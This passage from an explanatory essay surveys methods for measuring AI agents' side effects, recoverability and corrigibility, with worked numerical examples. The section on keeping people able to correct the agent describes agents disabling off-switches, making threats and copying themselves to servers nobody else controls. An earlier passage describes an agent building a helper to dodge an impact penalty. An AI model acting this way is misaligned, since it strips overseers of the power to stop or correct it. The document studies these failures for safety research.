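Simulating the future doesn't catch every delayed effect. In *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020) describe an agent that must open a door to leave a house. If the door stays open, the wind will knock over a vase. The stepwise method penalises the agent for opening the door, but once the door is open, a broken vase becomes the default outcome, so the agent has no reason to close the door.

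Their alternative rewards the agent for remaining able to complete possible future tasks, but only tasks that would also have been possible if it had done nothing from the start. They prove that in a deterministic world this gives the agent no incentive to interfere with events that aren't its concern. In four gridworlds, a version that computed the reward exactly caused no side effects and no interference. That version ran out of memory on a larger puzzle, where a neural network that estimated the reward caused about one side effect per run, compared with three for an agent without the reward.

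This method again uses the inaction baseline, which led the earlier agent to put the vase back on the belt. In a deterministic world, the new reward creates the same incentives as relative reachability with that baseline. Closing the door and putting the vase back both undo an effect of the agent's own actions, and a measure that doesn't account for people's aims has no basis for encouraging one and discouraging the other.

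An agent might also avoid the penalty by building a second agent. AUP limits changes in what the first agent could achieve, so it may not restrain a helper that pursues the task while keeping the first agent's abilities close to the baseline. The Alignment Forum post *Stepwise inaction and non-indexical impact measures* argues that simulating inaction doesn't solve this problem. Once the helper exists, the comparison works like the inaction baseline, and a rule against gaining the power to increase certain rewards becomes a much weaker rule against actually increasing them.

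The original method offers no principled way to choose λ and no guarantee on the rate of violations. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) therefore replaces the auxiliary goals with scores from any set of overseers and adjusts λ after each observed loss.

### When states and actions change

The kernel assumes a fixed list of actions. Suppose the storage provider in the report example adds a recycle bin that keeps deleted files for 30 days. An agent that has deleted both copies can now restore them before five o'clock, so a doomed state has become viable without any change to the files.

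A new tool can't shrink the viability kernel if everything else stays the same, but it can shrink the invariance kernel, where every choice has to be safe. For example, a command that empties the whole folder and its recycle bin adds a way to fail. The command can also lower the agent's own safety value if the agent misuses it. If other people get the command too, even the viability kernel can shrink, because the agent can't stop them from using it.

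A new dependency, by contrast, can make a recoverable action fatal. Suppose restoring a file starts to require a login service that another company runs. If the service is down until evening, deleting the report is fatal even though the backup still exists. The state now has to include whether the service is running.

Relative reachability has a related problem because it averages over a fixed set of states. If an action puts 10 of 20 states out of reach, it scores 0.5. If a new tool opens up another 180 states that the action doesn't affect, the same action scores 0.05, although it still puts the same 10 states out of reach. Scores from before and after the new tool are not comparable unless the tester recomputes both over the same states.

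### When other people respond

If other people's actions also affect the next state, the transition rule becomes s′ = T(s, a, b), where b stands for what everyone else does. The statement "there exists an action that avoids failure" is then incomplete. A worst-case kernel is the largest set W of acceptable states such that

for every s in W there exists an action a such that T(s, a, b) ∈ W for every b

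A cooperative kernel requires only that some pair of actions a and b leads back into the set.

Suppose two cars are 100 m apart on a single-lane road, approaching each other at 20 m/s each. Both can brake at up to 5 m/s², and neither can reverse. If both drivers brake fully at once, each car needs 40 m to stop and they end up 20 m apart, so the state is in the cooperative kernel. If the other driver brakes at only 2.5 m/s², that car needs 80 m and the two collide. If the other driver might not brake at all, no distance is safe, because the other car would eventually hit even a stationary one.

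Worst-case analysis therefore classifies a crash as unavoidable in every encounter on this road, while cooperative analysis assumes that the other driver will brake whenever that would prevent a crash. It is more useful to assume a limit on the other driver's behaviour, for example that they will brake at 4 m/s² or more within half a second. At that limit, the driver travels 10 m before braking and another 50 m before stopping, so the two cars need exactly 100 m between them. A tester can check the assumption against records of real drivers, although drivers may change their behaviour when they learn that the automated car always gives way.

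Even willing partners can fail to coordinate. Two people who meet in a corridor can each step to the north side or the south side, and they pass safely if they choose different sides. If both choose at random, they collide half the time. If one person waits to see which side the other takes, that person can always avoid a collision. The kernel therefore also depends on who acts first and what each person can observe.

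### Keeping people able to correct the agent

If nobody can list the failures in advance, people may at least want to be able to intervene when they notice one. The target for a capture basin could then be the set of states in which people can stop the agent and change its instructions.

Whether this target can still be reached depends on who chooses the actions. *The shutdown problem*, a philosophy paper on agents that resist being turned off, lists several ways to do so, including disabling the off-switch, making threats and copying itself to new servers. An agent that has disabled its switch could perhaps enable it again, so the state would be in the capture basin if the agent chose every action. But if the agent might resist, people need a course of action that reaches the target whatever the agent does, and the states where they have one form a smaller basin. An agent that copies itself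 to servers nobody else controls could empty this smaller basin while leaving the larger one unchanged.

This concern is why AUP penalises gains as well as losses. Turner and colleagues want people to remain able to correct the agent, and the agent to remain able to act on the correction. An agent that avoids shutdown becomes better able to pursue almost every goal, so a penalty on losses alone wouldn't discourage it from doing so. Krakovna and colleagues found the same pattern in 2018. With the inaction baseline, agents disabled their off-switch when relative reachability or AUP penalised only losses, but not when the penalty also covered gains. However, penalising gains can also discourage useful improvements.

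AUP without a model of the future left the switch alone only when λ was above 1. At that setting, finishing the task and ending the run gives a negative reward of 1 − λ, so the agent never finishes. A test of correctability therefore has to check that the agent still does useful work.

Other researchers try to design agents that stay open to correction. *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2019) proves that one agent design does so in a broad range of simulated universes. The proof covers a version of the agent that leaves its own reward function untouched whenever one of its best actions allows this, and it requires the universe to meet a constraint. In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, Nayebi (2025) gives an agent five strictly ranked objectives: deference, preserving access to the off-switch, truthfulness, low impact (measured with an extension of AUP) and the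 task reward. For agents that act over many steps, Nayebi proves an upper limit on the probability of violating any of the safety properties, even if the agent has learned each objective with some error.

Keeping this target within reach helps with failures that people notice and can still repair, but not with a disclosed medical record or with damage that nobody discovers until the agent has finished its work.

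### Traps that nobody knows about

An agent that has never seen a cliff can't learn by trial and error that a fall is permanent. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) proves that this problem is unavoidable for asymptotically optimal agents, which eventually learn to act optimally in any environment from a given class.

Their theorem concerns strongly asymptotically optimal agents. In any environment with computable probabilities, such an agent eventually does as well as the best policy could from the agent's current position. This standard is lower than it sounds, because an agent stuck in a trap meets it once it does as well as the trap allows.

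The theorem also assumes that the true environment contains no "heaven", meaning that no course of action leads towards near-maximal reward for ever. Under these assumptions, any given event either happens or becomes inaccessible, with probability 1. An event is accessible if the agent keeps returning to some recognisable situation from which a fixed plan would cause the event with at least some minimum probability. If the event is the agent's destruction, the agent ends up either destroyed or unable to destroy itself, which Cohen and colleagues call being "incapacitated".

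The proof first shows that such an agent tries every plan again and again. For any plan, some computable environment matches everything the agent has seen so far and gives maximal reward for ever after one more attempt. The agent has to do well in every computable environment, so it can't rule this one out and stop trying the plan. If a plan has a 1% chance of destroying the agent each time, the agent has about a 5% chance of surviving 300 attempts, and that chance falls towards zero as the attempts continue. A second theorem reaches a slightly weaker conclusion for agents that only have to be optimal on average over time.

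The theorem does not establish when the destruction would happen. An agent's inability to destroy itself can also be harmless, and Cohen and colleagues note that "incapacitated" is the wrong word for a chess program. The theorem does not apply to an agent that stops exploring, because that agent gives up asymptotic optimality. They illustrate this with an agent that can take a guaranteed reward of 0.5 or try an alternative that might one day yield 1. At the start, one attempt raises the expected value from 0.5 to 0.5875. After a failed attempt at step 100, another would lower the expected value to at most about 0.455, so the agent sensibly stops trying.

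### Asking for help

Cohen and colleagues propose an agent called Mentee, which lets a mentor choose its exploratory actions. It defers to the mentor more often when it expects to learn more from doing so. In the long run, it performs at least as well as the mentor, and its probability of deferring falls to zero. The mentor doesn't need to be an expert, but people have to trust the mentor to avoid traps.

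*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) studies how much help such an agent needs. At each step, the agent faces a new situation and either acts or asks the mentor. The goal is for the agent's overall chance of avoiding catastrophe to approach the mentor's, while the share of steps in which it asks for help shrinks. An adversary may choose the situations, but the mentor always shows what they would do when asked.

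Plaut and colleagues assume throughout that copying what the mentor did in a similar situation is almost as safe as asking again. They still prove that an agent that asks ever more rarely is almost certain to cause a catastrophe in the worst case, even if the mentor never would. The proof divides the possible situations into many sections, and the right choice between two actions in one section is independent of the right choice in any other. Suppose there are 1,000 sections and a wrong choice carries an average 0.00025 risk of catastrophe. An agent that has asked about very few sections guesses wrong about half the time. Over a million steps, those risks add up to about 125, so the agent has practically no chance of avoiding a catastrophe.

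Their positive result also assumes that the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that an agent could learn if mistakes were harmless. The agent follows an ordinary learning algorithm, but asks for help if the mentor has never chosen the proposed action in a sufficiently similar situation. As the number of steps grows, both the extra risk and the share of steps on which the agent asks for help go to zero.

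In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) extend this to agents that also have to earn rewards in a world with permanent consequences. They criticise asymptotic optimality with an example in which an agent chooses between two doors, one leading to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever. An agent that picks the wrong door counts as optimal from then on, because nothing it does afterwards can change its reward. They instead compare the agent with a mentor who started from the same place, so picking the wrong door still counts against the agent.

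Over T steps, both the lost reward and the number of questions grow roughly as

T^((2n+1)/(2n+2))

where n is the number of dimensions needed to describe a situation. Ignoring constants and logarithms, an agent with n = 1 asks for help in about 3% of its first million steps. With n = 12, it asks in about 59%, and it would need around 10³⁹ steps to reach 3%. The guarantee also assumes that the agent can measure perfectly how unfamiliar a situation is, which Plaut and colleagues compare to a major unsolved problem in machine learning. They say that the algorithm isn't ready for practical use.

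In *When to Ask for Help*, Xie, Tajwar and colleagues (2022) trained simulated agents to detect states they couldn't leave without outside assistance, such as when a robot arm has pushed an object off a table. Their agents needed less practice and fewer interventions than those trained with existing methods. But these agents could learn from entering such states because someone was there to rescue them, which wouldn't be possible in a real trap.

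Mentee and the two methods by Plaut and colleagues aim to match a mentor rather than the best possible policy, so they do not contradict the theorem about curious agents. A tester can partly check whether an agent behaves this way by placing it in unfamiliar situations and recording how often it asks before acting.

### Questions that no algorithm can always answer

Even when people know a system's rules exactly, they may have no general way to tell which states it can reach. In *Reachability analysis of dynamical systems having piecewise-constant derivatives*, Asarin, Maler and Pnueli (1995) consider a point that moves through a space divided into finitely many flat-sided regions. The point moves in a straight line at constant speed within each region and changes direction only at the boundaries. They study whether some path that starts in a flat-sided set P reaches another flat-sided set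 Q.

Asarin and colleagues give a procedure that always answers correctly in two dimensions, and prove that none exists in three or more. *On some relations between dynamical systems and transition systems* (1994) shows that a three-dimensional system of this kind can simulate any Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer. The digits of a coordinate can store an unlimited amount of data, and crossing a boundary can perform a step of the computation. A procedure that always predicted correctly where the point would go in such a system could therefore predict whether any program would eventually stop, which Alan Turing proved impossible in 1936.

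The agent has no choices in these systems, so the difficulty doesn't come from searching for the best policy. Asarin and Schneider show in *Widening the boundary between decidable and undecidable hybrid systems* that the question is also undecidable for some two-dimensional systems with more complicated rules.

These results rule out a program that gives the right answer for every such system, but people can still solve particular cases or compute a cautious approximation of a kernel. Finite models avoid the problem because each round of the deletion procedure either removes at least one state or ends the calculation. But a computer that stores three coordinates with 64 bits each has about 6 × 10⁵⁷ possible states, so the guarantee that deletion will end is of no practical use.

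A time limit also avoids the problem if each step is computable and the number of possible choices is finite. Suppose an agent starts a program that it can't stop, and the program will delete both copies of the report when it finishes. The report survives forever only if the program never finishes, and no method can determine this for all programs. Checking whether the report survives until five o'clock only requires simulating the program up to that time.

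Nayebi proves a similar result for correction. No algorithm can decide, for every agent that an attacker might have modified, whether the agent will ever violate the conditions for corrigibility. However, Nayebi also gives a randomised method that certifies safety over a limited number of steps in a reasonable amount of time.

### What a conditional number is worth

The usual response to these problems is to specify a failure set, a time limit and a list of actions, and to report recoverability under those conditions. The result can be useful without covering every possible event, just as a bridge's 40-tonne load rating is useful even though it doesn't cover a ship hitting a pier.

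Conditional results also hold up better under some changes than others. In the table, "recoverable" means that the agent can avoid failure for the whole test period. Each row changes one condition and keeps the rest the same.

| Change | A recoverable state | A doomed state |
|---|---|---|
| More failures on the list | May become doomed | Stays doomed |
| More actions for the agent | Stays recoverable | May become recoverable |
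| Longer time limit | May become doomed | Stays doomed |
| Fewer limits on what an opponent may do | May become doomed | Stays doomed |

If a test proves that an agent entered a doomed state, adding forgotten failures to the list can't overturn that result. But a clean record may mean only that the list is too short, as when a break-in at a real company counted as progress in the cybersecurity exercises.

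The objection becomes stronger as developers use the test to improve their agents. Suppose an agent has a 4% chance of causing a listed failure and a 1% chance of causing an unlisted one. Training then cuts the chance of a listed failure to 0.1% without changing the chance of an unlisted one. The measured risk falls by a factor of 40, but the total falls only from 5% to 1.1%, and unlisted failures now make up about 91% of it. If the unlisted failures are also more serious, the measured risk covers very little of the remaining harm.

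Whether the number is still useful depends on how closely the two kinds of failure are related. The AUP experiments offer some evidence that they can be closely related. Turner and colleagues scored side effects with a penalty the agents never saw, and agents that preserved their ability to achieve random goals avoided those side effects anyway. But the experiments used tiny worlds in which one crate or switch affected almost every goal. Disclosing a patient's records might leave every file in place and every tool working, so a measure of what the agent can still do might barely change.

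Testers can withhold some failures from the people who train the agent. If training reduces the listed failures but not the withheld ones, the improvement hasn't spread beyond the list. To estimate how many failures are still missing, testers can ask two teams to list failures independently. If one team finds 40, the other finds 30 and 24 appear on both lists, the method ecologists use to estimate animal populations gives a total of 40 × 30 / 24 = 50. Together the teams have found 46, so about four are missing. That estimate is probably too low, because a failure that is hard for one team to imagine is likely to be hard for the other.
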